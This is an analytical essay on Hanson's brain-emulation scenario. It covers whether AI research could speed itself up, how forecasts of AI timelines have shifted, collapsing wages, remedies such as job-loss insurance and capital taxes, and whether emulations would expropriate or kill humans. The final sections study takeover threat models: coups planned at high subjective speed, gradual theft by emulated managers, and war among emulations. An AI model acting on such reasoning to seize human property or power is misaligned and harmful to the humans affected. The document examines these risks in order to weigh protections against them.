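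To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported, in the company's own survey, that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. If it were accurate, the gain would be 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive.

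At 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so each round of improvement is a little over half the size of the one before. The loop would more than double the pace of progress, but the pace would not grow without limit.

Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all parts of AI development are included. That would raise r to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, enough for acceleration to sustain itself. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. At the top of that range, the product is 0.28, or about 0.6 with the higher value of r. The published estimates therefore leave open whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it doesn't yet but appears to be getting stronger.

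AI-driven progress in algorithms could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each take half of the computing. If AI cuts the computing for one step to almost nothing but can't improve the other, efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. Some improvements in algorithms also seem to work only with large amounts of computing. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping until somebody builds more chips. In an emulation economy, employers would want those same chips to run emulated workers.

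An acceleration might also be limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics. Emulations could then lose those jobs quickly and keep others for much longer.

Emulations could make rapid progress on ordinary AI without a self-sustaining loop. The condition for such a loop assumes that outside inputs stay fixed, but in Hanson's scenario researchers and computers double every month. With a return of 1, efficiency would also double every month, and a year would produce about seven and a half years of progress at the recent pace. If ordinary AI was ten years away at that pace when emulations took over, they would need about 16 months to develop it. This matches Hanson's estimate of a year or two, but only because of the assumed ten years.

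### Whether ordinary AI was centuries away

Hanson started from the estimate that ordinary AI would need two to four centuries. At that rate, AI research covers only 5% to 10% of the distance in twenty years. AI Impacts has summarised his reasons for expecting slow progress. Among them, he thought that most innovation consists of many small steps, and the current boom did not look different to him from earlier ones. He argued that if nobody knows how many of these steps remain, we have little reason to think that we are five years from the end rather than halfway.

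In 1983 Hanson read about impressive demonstrations of AI, left graduate school and spent nine years on AI research, only to find that human-level AI was nowhere near. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when demonstrations of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and offered to bet that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. He thought emulations "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

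Progress since then has been much faster than his estimate implied. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research, the models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months. These are the companies' own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but the figures concern the kind of research that would have to improve for ordinary AI to catch up with people.

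Outside observers have also revised their views. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in 2026 that AI coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. It considers METR's time horizons flawed but still the best single guide to when coding will be automated. These measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October that AI agents would take a decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

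Hanson's expectation about hardware has also held up poorly. He thought AI would slow down relative to other fields because computer hardware would improve more slowly. But companies can also buy more hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

His preferred indicator, the share of world income that goes to AI, supports him better. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They also note that AI systems that beat people at well-defined optimisation problems still do badly at complex debugging. AI can evidently improve a great deal before most firms notice any benefit.

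But a small share is little reassurance if it grows quickly. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy and triples every year reaches a tenth of it in a little over four years. By the time the share was high enough to convince Hanson, little time might be left.

The estimate of two to four centuries no longer looks credible, at least for programming and AI research. AI may still take more than a few years to do every human job, since the last tasks may be much harder. But emulations are probably decades away, and ordinary AI will be at least halfway to human level by then unless its progress slows a great deal.

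Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk on *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. On the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he discussed human-level AI within 60 to 90 years and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. Such a pause would presumably delay emulations as well as AI, so it would not by itself change whether emulations or human-level AI came first.

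### If ordinary AI comes first

The emulation era might never happen if equally capable ordinary AI came first. Scanning a human brain could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors would have much less reason to pay for it if they could rent AI workers instead. Some people would still want emulations of themselves or their relatives, and ordinary AI might make the scanning and modelling far cheaper. Emulations might therefore arrive sooner than they otherwise would, but employers would no longer need them.

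Hanson disagrees. He argues that ordinary software owes much of its success against human workers to better hardware, while brains are stuck with the hardware they have. Emulations would run on the same computers as other software, so they could take back jobs that humans had lost. He also thinks brains integrate many skills unusually well, which software might take a long time to match. He says his book would still describe the emulations' part of the economy even if they earned only 10% of world income. He once gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being useful, without assuming that its premises held, and later raised that to 80%.

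This requires some jobs in which a copied human is worth more than ordinary AI on hardware of the same price. Such jobs may exist, especially if customers want to deal with a person or if AI progress stalls. But even a simple model of a human brain would fill the memory of thousands of today's best chips, so early emulations would be at a considerable disadvantage. Hanson also assumes that ordinary AI improves by accumulating many separate tools and that no single team will find a way to do nearly all mental work. If companies can extend one kind of AI system from writing to programming and then to research, fewer jobs will be left for emulations to take back.

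The argument about growth doesn't depend on emulations. In his answer about AI timelines, Hanson applies it to any human-level AI that is as cheap to rent as a human worker, and says that output could then double "every few months or even faster". He reasons that a factory produces goods worth as much as itself within a few months, so factories that could also make their own workers would double as quickly. American manufacturing figures suggest about two years rather than a few months, but either estimate applies equally to emulations and other human-level AI.

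The wage argument applies less fully to ordinary AI. Human pay would still fall towards the cost of hardware and energy in any job that ordinary AI did as well as a person, but people may keep an advantage in more jobs than they would against emulations.

Hanson's ladder estimate of how long the era would last counts the steps from emulations to ordinary AI, so it no longer applies once ordinary AI has arrived. His other estimate, the historical count, could still apply. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade to an economy dominated by AI, either as emulations or in "more alien forms", with another jump in growth plausible within a year or two after that.

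It would be harder to say when an era of ordinary AI workers had ended, though, because each version is replaced by a slightly better version of the same thing, whereas emulations would be replaced by a different kind of worker. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch index. A company could replace all of its AI workers several times a year without anyone being able to say when one era ended and the next began.

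## What humans would live on

Most people live on wages, either their own or a relative's, and competition from emulations would push those wages down towards the cost of running an emulation. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson counted the cost of the hardware, a share of the training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. The share of the training would be tiny. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and employers use a million copies of her, it adds one dollar per copy.

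The cost of running an emulation doesn't depend on what a human needs to live. Suppose emulations cost $2 an hour when they arrive and hardware prices halve every two years. Six years later, a human doing the same work would earn 25 cents an hour, or $2 for an eight-hour day. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom reasons similarly and expects capital owners to receive practically all income.

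A legal minimum wage for emulations would also protect human pay, but Hanson told io9 that firms would evade it by running hidden copies, and that places with such laws would be at a disadvantage to places without them.

People have worried for two centuries that machines can make a country richer and its workers poorer. The economist Paul Krugman recounts that David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery during the Industrial Revolution and concluded that it was hurting workers. Economists still argue about whether he was right, partly because the data for early nineteenth-century Britain are limited.

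### When wages would fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model production as a large number of small tasks, all of which are needed. Machines can do a fraction F of them and people can do any of them. Let L be the number of workers and K the stock of machines, counted by how many workers' jobs they could do. If people do only what machines can't, each human task gets L/(1 − F) of work and each machine task gets K/F. Human work is the scarcer of the two, and earns more than machine work, as long as

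F < K/(K + L)

With nine machines per worker, the limit is 90%. If machines can do more than 90% of tasks, some people have to take tasks that a machine could do. Since all workers are alike in the simple version of the model, everyone's wage then drops to what a machine earns. Investors can raise the limit by building more machines, to 99% with 99 per worker, but no number is enough once machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

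*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises simulations of full automation within twenty years and within five. In the twenty-year case, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do the last task. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but some very hard ones remain. Wages collapse, then recover once investors have built enough machines to make human labour scarce again. People without savings would still need something to live on until wages recovered.

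Emulations resemble the five-year case most closely, because a good emulation can do every mental task that its original could.

### Work that people might still want from humans

The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thinks machines will always complement people, though not always the same people. *Superintelligence 17* quotes him on a doctor he had just heard speak. Her work sounded to him like that of a therapist, friend and motivational coach, and he doubted machines would replace her. He expects people who work well with machines to get very rich and employ others as, in effect, personal servants, who would also earn a fair amount.

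Cowen also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. This implies that people could find work, but it could still pay only 25 cents an hour. *Dos Capital*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Paul Crowley asking why anyone would employ him if a machine does everything he does, better and for less than it costs him to eat.

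An emulation of Cowen's doctor would also have her manner with patients, so humans would keep only the jobs where customers care that the worker is human or tradition requires a human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Hanson told io9 that human servants might become status symbols for the rich.

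Even a weak preference for human workers could eventually support many people. If rich humans came to spend 256 times as much as before, and spent one dollar in every 256 on human workers, those workers would receive as much as the rich used to spend on everything. But relying on this demand would be a poor plan at the start, because a worker who loses her job in the first month needs money before her future customers have become that rich.

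### A smaller share of a much larger economy

Total human income could still soar, because humans would begin the period owning nearly everything. For example, suppose output doubles every month while human assets double only about every six weeks, or eight times a year.

| After | World output | Human wealth | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | All |
| 3 months | 8 times | 4 times | 1/2 |
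| 6 months | 64 times | 16 times | 1/4 |
| 1 year | 4,096 times | 256 times | 1/16 |
| 2 years | 16.8 million times | 65,536 times | 1/256 |

At this growth rate, humans would fall behind if they spent a third of their investment income while emulations and their firms reinvested everything. Someone who did this with $10,000 in a fund that grew with the economy would earn about $1,600 in the first week, spend about $530 of it, and have over $2.5 million after a year. If output instead doubled every year, a rate with better support, the same changes would take twelve years rather than one. The $10,000 would then provide roughly $2,300 to spend in the first year, so its owner would still need a job or help from others.

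Bostrom describes a much bleaker possibility, in which most humans are "idle rentiers" who barely get by on savings or state support and can't afford the new medicines. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18* considers this unlikely and argues that humans would do quite well if they had some investments, didn't lose too much of their property to theft or trickery, and didn't have too many children. Bostrom's scenario seems more likely for people who start with nothing.

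The human share could also shrink faster than in the table. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, expects human investors to prosper only briefly, because emulations would outcompete them and resources would flow to the firms that emulations control. A human who checks her portfolio once a month would be trading against managers who have had 83 subjective years to think since she last looked. An index fund, which holds a little of everything, would partly protect her. But a reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that fast transitions create new kinds of capital that no index covers and that the AIs would know about first. He expects the human share to fall to roughly zero.

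Trammell and Patel's own evidence partly supports him. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and ordinary savers can't easily buy shares in these firms. If the fastest-growing emulation firms stayed private, a fund of public shares would grow more slowly than the economy.

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can replace all labour, the owners of capital will eventually receive nearly all income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this would happen only in extreme cases, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps earning more than savers require, however much of it there is. Otherwise capital's share of income might rise from about a third to 60% or 70% and stop there. Fast progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, which reduces what their owners earn.

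This is a good objection for ordinary AI that leaves some jobs to people, but emulations come close to meeting Albrecht's first condition. Human labour's share could also shrink to almost nothing without that labour becoming worthless. If there were a thousand emulated workers for every human one, all earning the same wage, humans would receive about a thousandth of all wages.

### Land, energy and food

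A human with 256 times her old wealth could still struggle to afford rent and food if they cost a thousand times as much. Emulations don't eat, but they need energy and space for their hardware, and a farmer could earn more from solar panels than from wheat if emulations paid enough for the electricity. Korinek and Suh find that inputs in fixed supply, such as minerals, could eventually stop growth and worsen the outlook for wages.

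Farmland could come under pressure within the first year, even though natural resources earn little of today's income. Trammell and Patel note that 400 acres of pasture in Montana cost no more than a typical American house. But monthly doubling could use up the power from solar panels on all the world's land within nine months. That is hard to reconcile with Hanson's expectation, quoted in Reason, that the emulations' successors could fill the Earth within a few decades.

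Still, humans don't need much. Eight billion people use about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. Even if factories made all of it from electricity and wasted 95% of the electricity, this would take 16 terawatts, or about 0.3% of what those panels could supply. If humans owned a sixteenth of the economy, they could easily pay for that. Many would also own the land and gain from higher rents. The people at risk would be tenants without investments, whose food and housing would get more expensive as their wages fell.

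### People and countries that own little

Even in rich countries, many people own almost nothing that would grow with the economy. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half owns 1%.

Poorer Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Hanson told The World Transformed that people should prepare by diversifying early against a sudden fall in wages and a sudden rise in the returns to capital and real estate. Trammell and Patel are much less hopeful about houses. Most of a cheap house's value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people, and a robot factory needs neither. A house would at least protect its owner from rising rents, but it wouldn't pay for food.

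*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) illustrates how averages can mislead. In one of its simulations, automation raises total consumption by 18% and the capital stock by 63%. In another, total consumption also rises, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without automation, because machines compete with them for work and they have hardly any income from assets.

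Whole countries could be in the same position. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because they could import machines and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, poor countries will lose this way of catching up, and a country's income per person will depend mostly on how much capital it starts with. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a similar warning from Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz about development strategies based on cheap labour. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but foreigners often own these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

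*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats countries behind the technological frontier separately, because much of the income from their AI and machines would go abroad. It makes no difference to people in such a country whether foreigners or independent AI systems receive this income, because their government can't easily tax it in either case.

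### Saving and insuring in advance

Relief would have to come quickly, because people without savings could not wait months for money to buy food. If a parliament took six months to agree on a benefit for people who had lost their jobs, a good part of Hanson's emulation era might already be over. The most useful remedies are therefore ones set up beforehand that start paying without a new decision.

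Hanson has proposed one in the blog post *robots took most jobs insurance*. First, somebody defines an event E, for example that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some date D. A financial firm then takes diversified assets, such as shares in a global index fund, and splits each one into two claims. One claim becomes the whole asset if E happens by the date, and the other becomes the whole asset if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so together they must cost as much as the asset itself:

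p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E)

If a share costs $100 and investors think E has a 5% chance, the first claim should cost about $5 and the second about $95. Workers would buy the first, and less worried investors would buy the second, making an extra profit if people keep their jobs. No insurer can go bankrupt, because the asset backing the claims already exists. The prices would also show everyone how likely investors think mass job loss is. Workers who lose their jobs early could sell their claims before E happens, and as D approached, workers would switch to claims with later dates.

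Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. The policy would pay out $30,000 in assets, equal to one year's pay. At an ordinary 5% return, those assets would earn $1,500 a year, which is not enough to live on. If output doubled every year and returns rose to match, they would earn almost $21,000 a year, and if it doubled every month, nearly $5,000 a week. So the $300 premium would buy enough to live on only if job loss and very fast growth arrived together. The policy would also pay nothing if the same fall in employment took twelve years rather than ten.

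Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. A harder problem is that people who own nothing are also the least able to afford $300 a year. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy the claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their citizens. He hasn't persuaded anyone to set up the scheme, and he notes that regulations may prevent firms from selling such claims to workers.

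Governments could also give people capital directly. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with a temporary ban on selling it. This could work well over a generation. But if the era lasted only a year or two, most children would still be under 18 when it ended, so a government expecting this would have to give everyone shares beforehand.

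### Taxes and transfers

Growiec and colleagues compare many policies, including basic incomes, taxes on robots and land, and permits for computing power. They expect the owners of computing hardware and robots to receive a growing share of income, eventually nearly all of it, so only policies that affect these owners can reduce inequality for long. They favour either giving people capital or taxing capital income to fund a basic income that rises with it.

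Today's tax systems depend heavily on wages. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if automation made the European Union's economy 12% larger and tax rates stayed the same, government deficits would grow by nearly 1% of value added, because income would move from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. Governments could manage that if the growth took a decade, but in Hanson's scenario it takes five days.

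The tax needed to support everyone would eventually be very small. Once output is 4,096 times as large as it is today, 1% of it would be about 41 times today's entire world output. Mowshowitz makes this point against Trammell and Patel, who want a high, progressive tax on capital to limit inequality. He sees nothing wrong with someone else owning a galaxy as long as he has plenty himself, though he agrees that great wealth can buy power.

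Supporting people would be harder at the start, before output had grown much. Paying everyone a tenth of today's average income would take 10% of output on the first day, and that share would fall to 1% only once output had grown tenfold. This would take a little over three months if output doubled monthly, and more than three years if it doubled yearly. With slower growth, governments would have more time to act but would have to spend a larger share of output for longer.

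Investors can also move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. She puts all her new investment in the other. With returns of 5% a year, she would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. At the returns that monthly doubling implies, this would take less than three weeks, if she could build factories that fast. Trammell and Patel therefore think only a globally coordinated tax would work for long. Albrecht adds that while people still have jobs, a tax on capital also hurts workers, because it leaves them with fewer machines to work with.

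A tax on land avoids both problems, since nobody can move land or stop producing it. Trammell and Patel reject it as a cure for inequality because it can't raise more than the 5% or so of income that natural resources earn. But 5% would be more than enough to feed and house everyone once output had grown a few dozenfold.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further proposals, including sovereign wealth funds, clauses that oblige firms to share windfall profits, and taxes that firms pay in shares rather than cash. A public fund that already owned shares would need no new tax when wages fell, and its value would rise as the firms' value rose. Hanson (2015) points out in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* that the case for transfers doesn't depend on robots. People who dislike inequality could set up a basic income that responds to it automatically, whatever its cause. He also complains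 that the plan he was reviewing would help only poor Americans. If emulations crowd into a few cities, most people who need support will live under governments that can't tax the emulations, and Hanson warns that plans to tax some local citizens to support others can fail badly.

### A common pool and minds that can copy themselves

Bostrom warns against giving every new human, emulation or other AI resources from a common fund, because the kinds that reproduce most would multiply until the fund could barely support anyone. The same could happen with humans alone, but it would take generations. Copies of a single emulation that doubled in number every day would outnumber eight billion humans in 33 days.

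The fund would pay for the hardware that new copies need. Suppose each mind receives $20 a day and an emulation costs $2 a day to run. Each copy brings in $18 a day more than it costs, which pays for hardware for more copies. Copying remains worthwhile until the payment per mind falls to about $2 a day. That is enough to run an emulation but too little for a human to survive on, so humans would run out of money first.

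Bostrom's solution is to make parents provide for their offspring from their own resources. Readers of *Superintelligence 18* worked out a version for emulations, in which all copies of one person would form a unit that receives a single basic income regardless of its size. Anyone who made another copy would have to support it from that income. Hanson also likes to think of copies as clans, and a commenter noted that families already support themselves in an ordinary market economy.

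The rule gets harder to apply as copies diverge. After a subjective century apart, two copies might have little in common, and one might reasonably want her own income. The proposal's author suggested a yearly quota of new units, tied to economic growth. Without a quota, people could drain the fund by splitting up their clans. Another reader doubted that anything less than a single world authority could enforce limits on copying.

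A simpler rule would pay only biological humans. Their numbers can't change much in a year or two, so the fund would be safe for the whole emulation era. But the rule would exclude emulations who might be just as poor and might think and feel as humans do.

### Life without work

Caplan complains on Econlib that *The Age of Em* hardly mentions what he considers its most important subject, the lives of biological humans. By Hanson's own account, these humans become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight. Caplan wants to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, politics and religion. Hanson answered that very little happens to biological humans in the emulation era, so giving them as much space as the emulations would have made the book very short.

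The short timescale supports Hanson on some of these questions. A child conceived on the first day of monthly doubling would be born into an economy 512 times as large, and the era might end before she could walk. That would be too short a period to reveal much about changes in family size. If output instead doubled yearly and the era lasted eight or ten years, a whole cohort would grow up without expecting to work, and Caplan's questions would deserve a good part of the book.

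Losing nearly all paid work within a few years would be a large change even if nothing else happened. *Superintelligence 17* suggests that people would cope, since students and people who live in luxury seem to do all right without jobs. It also suggests that unemployed people and some retired people do less well because they have lost a source of purpose and respect, and that this would matter less if nobody earned respect by earning money. The post calls this speculation.

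Studies of retired and unemployed people can show how people react to losing their routine and colleagues, but not what happens when everybody stops working at once and many of them become rich. Most retired people expected to stop and had years to prepare. Unemployed people usually lose income and standing at the same time, while their neighbours still go to work. Attitudes to work would probably change more slowly than the economy. An electrician who has been proud of her trade for thirty years would still feel its loss after a year, even if her savings had grown 256-fold.

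## Whether humans would keep their property and their lives

Savings that grow 256-fold in a year are only useful to humans if the emulations who run the economy let humans keep them. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they would, based on how people treat the retired.

### The retiree argument

In the passage of *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, Hanson gives two main reasons why workers today don't kill retirees and share out their houses and pensions, though they could. Robbing retirees would threaten the legal and financial systems that everybody else relies on, and most workers have retired relatives or friends.

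He thinks both reasons could also restrain emulations. If emulations kept their savings in the same markets as humans and used the same or closely connected courts, an emulation who saw the courts stop protecting humans' property could no longer be sure that her own was safe. Many early emulations would also know and like particular humans.

Today's workers also expect to retire one day. Emulations can't expect to become human, as Hanson admits, but they can expect to retire, because their minds become too inflexible to compete after a subjective century or two. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) shows how little an emulation's retirement might cost. Suppose running at human speed costs $100 a year and an emulation has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed she needs ten cents a year, which a bond paying 1% provides indefinitely. But the bond must keep paying for a thousand calendar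 years to give her one more subjective year, so she has even more reason than a human to want secure property.

Even a selfish majority might hesitate to rob a minority. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson returns to an example from 1994, in which short people plot to kill all the tall people in one night. Coordinating the plot takes effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Victims who lived among the plotters would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest another target. If the plot succeeded, the next one, perhaps against blond people a week later, would be easier to organise.

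The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to take the victim's side whenever the strong attack the weak. Anyone who wants to break the commitment must recruit a majority before loyal members find out and punish the plotters. Such a commitment could protect even people with no power, as long as many separate agents share the power. It would fail if a few closely cooperating emulations were stronger than everyone else combined.

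### Caplan's calculation

Caplan objects that emulations would have thousands of years to change their minds. Even if each generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he writes on Econlib, the chance per human year is around 40%.

If each generation has the same independent chance h, the chance that at least one of n generations does it is

1 − (1 − h)^n

With h at .005, the risk over a hundred generations is 39%, so Caplan's figure is right for that many generations. But a hundred generations of 25 years take 2,500 years, and at 1,000 times human speed a calendar year contains only 1,000 subjective years. That is 40 generations, for a risk of 18%. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson 2016) similarly puts "a few millennia" of history in a few calendar years. Over a two-year era the risk would be 33%. If a generation is instead a whole working career of a subjective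 century, only ten fit into a calendar year and the risk is 5%.

Caplan offers the 0.5% as an illustration and doesn't derive it. Still, the cumulative risk would be small only if institutions were remarkably stable. For the risk over 40 generations to stay below 5%, the risk in each generation would have to be below about one in 780.

In their exchange on Econlib, Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He said that even if humans survive the year or two of the emulation era, he can say little about what happens afterwards and can offer few guarantees. Caplan answered that his calculation made it likely that emulations would wipe humans out after one year, and asked what was wrong with it. His own figure put the probability somewhat below half, but he was right to press the question, because his calculation was about the era itself and Hanson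 didn't explain why the risk during that time would be low.

### What makes the risk add up

The total danger depends on whether danger grows with subjective time, calendar time or economic change. The table compares two eras, each with ten doublings of output and emulations that are assumed to run at 1,000 times human speed.

| If the chance of seizure is 0.5% per | Ten-month era, output doubles monthly | Ten-year era, output doubles yearly |
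|---|---|---|
| 25 subjective years | 15% | 87% |
| Calendar year | 0.4% | 5% |
| Doubling of output | 5% | 5% |

Emulations could plan a coup or adopt a new ideology as fast as they think, so much of the political risk probably grows with the subjective time they experience. Seizing humans' shares might then take only a court order and a change to a database. Killing billions of people would take longer, because weapons and robots have to move through the physical world. Economic growth also affects the risk, because it changes who holds power and humans' share of wealth.

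The 87% is probably too high even if Caplan's 0.5% is right. Hanson expects emulations to run only fast enough to fit a career inside one doubling. With yearly doubling, that would be about 100 times human speed, and a ten-year era would contain 40 generations rather than 400. The risk would then be 18%, close to that of the ten-month era.

Caplan's formula also assumes that each generation's risk is independent of the last. But if the first twenty generations left humans alone, their institutions were probably sound, and the twenty-first would be less likely to attack. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that the institutions are so weak that every generation has a 10% chance of seizing human property, and a 19-in-20 chance that they pose no risk. The first generation's risk is again 0.5%, but the total after 40 generations is just under 5% and can never exceed 5%. About two-thirds of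 the danger would come in the first three months. This example is too optimistic, because no real institution is perfectly safe, but it shows that Caplan's method can easily overstate the total.

Emulations might also change less from one generation to the next than humans do. An employer could start a new worker from an old scan, and that worker would remember her human family as if she had seen them the day before. If employers did this often, emulations' attitudes to humans might change slowly. Hanson expects one division in emulation society to be between those who remember the human era and those who don't.

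### How humans would differ from retirees

Most retirees have children or former colleagues who still work. Far fewer humans would have such ties to emulations, because most emulations would be copies of about 1,000 people. If each of those people had a hundred close relatives and friends, only one human in 80,000 would be close to any of them. Everyone else would have to rely on emulations' general goodwill. Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans, but not respect.

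Employers might weaken even those feelings. Slate Star Codex raises the concern that they would adjust emulated minds, much as a strong stimulant would, until the workers could think only about their tasks. Such workers might not plot against humans, but they probably would not defend them either.

Slate Star Codex suggests that retired emulations might gain disproportionate political influence, as retired Americans have, and use it to protect slow people with property. But Americans keep their full vote when they retire, whereas Hanson thinks emulation democracies would probably weight votes by speed. A human would then have a thousandth of a typical emulation's vote, if she could vote at all, and an emulation retired at a thousandth of human speed would have a millionth.

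An even greater difference is that humans and emulations would live apart. In 1994 Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. He advised letting uploads live and work among ordinary people, and warned against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Yet in his later scenario, the emulations' cities are probably inhospitable to humans, who mostly live elsewhere. The two groups would share markets and perhaps courts, but little else.

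*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why an obvious dividing line between groups is dangerous. Plotters are more willing to act if they expect everyone on their side to join in, and a clear line makes it obvious who is on their side. It also weakens the fear of setting a precedent, because the majority can rob everyone across the line and then stop. The line between biological people and software is about as clear as a line can be, so retired emulations might feel quite safe after an attack on humans. The essay recommends having many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, and opposes separate laws for each group. Plans such as a basic income for biological humans only conflict with this advice, because they would write the line into law.

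As humans came to own a smaller share of the economy, emulations would have less reason to rob them. In the example of monthly doubling, humans own half of everything after three months, and taking it would double the emulations' wealth, which about a month of growth would do anyway. After a year humans own a sixteenth, and taking it would make emulations about 7% richer, which is less than three days' growth. Emulations as a group would therefore be most tempted at the start, when they also depend most on humans.

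A small group of emulations could still gain a great deal by taking human property. If, after a year, a city with 1% of the emulations' wealth took everything humans owned, it would become nearly eight times as rich. Hanson thinks emulations could easily buy the rest of the Earth but wouldn't care enough to do so, beyond securing energy, raw materials and cooling. With monthly doubling, though, those needs could soon require most of the land.

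Humans could also lose their property without a revolt. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that a majority can fairly easily steal from a minority and call it justice. Emulated managers could raise their own pay or sell new shares cheaply to one another, and human owners might not notice for months. When a reader suggested that humans would control emulations, Hanson asked him to consider how much control stockholders really have over public firms. If the theft were gradual, retired emulations might never be alarmed enough to resist it.

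### Past expropriations

Hanson wrote in 1994 that revolts by one part of a society against another are rare. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that there had been a great many in the past two centuries, though he had also read that genocides were killing a shrinking share of the world's people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. It guesses that they are usually much better off with the law than without it, but says this is not based on extensive research.

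Owning businesses that a country needs does not always protect the owners. In 1972 Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asian minority, who owned much of the country's trade and industry, 90 days to leave, and the government took over their businesses despite the damage to the economy.

Some groups have kept their wealth while the economy outgrew them. Britain's landowners became a smaller part of the economy as industry expanded in the nineteenth century, but most kept their estates, and many invested in railways and mines. They also sat in Parliament and married into the new industrial families. Native Americans, however, lost most of their land to a faster-growing population of settlers, often despite treaties. They had their own governments and few ties to most settlers.

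These cases fit Hanson's view that integration protects people, but there are too few of them to establish a probability. Humans in his scenario would have investments in the new economy, as the landowners did, but would live apart from its workers, as many Native Americans lived apart from the settlers.

Hanson noted in 1994 that slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled too, so how humans treated the first emulations could matter. Caplan thinks employers would copy the humblest and most docile workers, who would pose no serious threat, and would terrorise emulations who couldn't quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists as evidence that fear can motivate difficult work. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical jobs, and he expects low wages to remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Selecting for docility would probably make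 revolt less likely, but a docile emulation might also obey a manager's order to seize human property.

### War, financial collapse and heat

Humans could die or lose everything even if no emulation wanted their property. Hanson thinks the main long-run danger to humans and nature is probably instability among emulations, such as wars or revolutions. Retired emulations would face the same danger, so he expects them to help humans promote peace. Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical bombing of a data centre that kills an emulation only a couple of subjective minutes into her retirement.

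Hanson sees reasons to expect both more and less war. Poverty might make emulations more warlike, but their greater subjective age might make them less so. Their large cities would probably fight fewer small wars but more big ones. Emulations, unlike humans, could restart from backups and so need not fear death, although they would still fear the destruction. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans and their cities fought a war once every subjective century, humans would live through ten wars in a calendar year.

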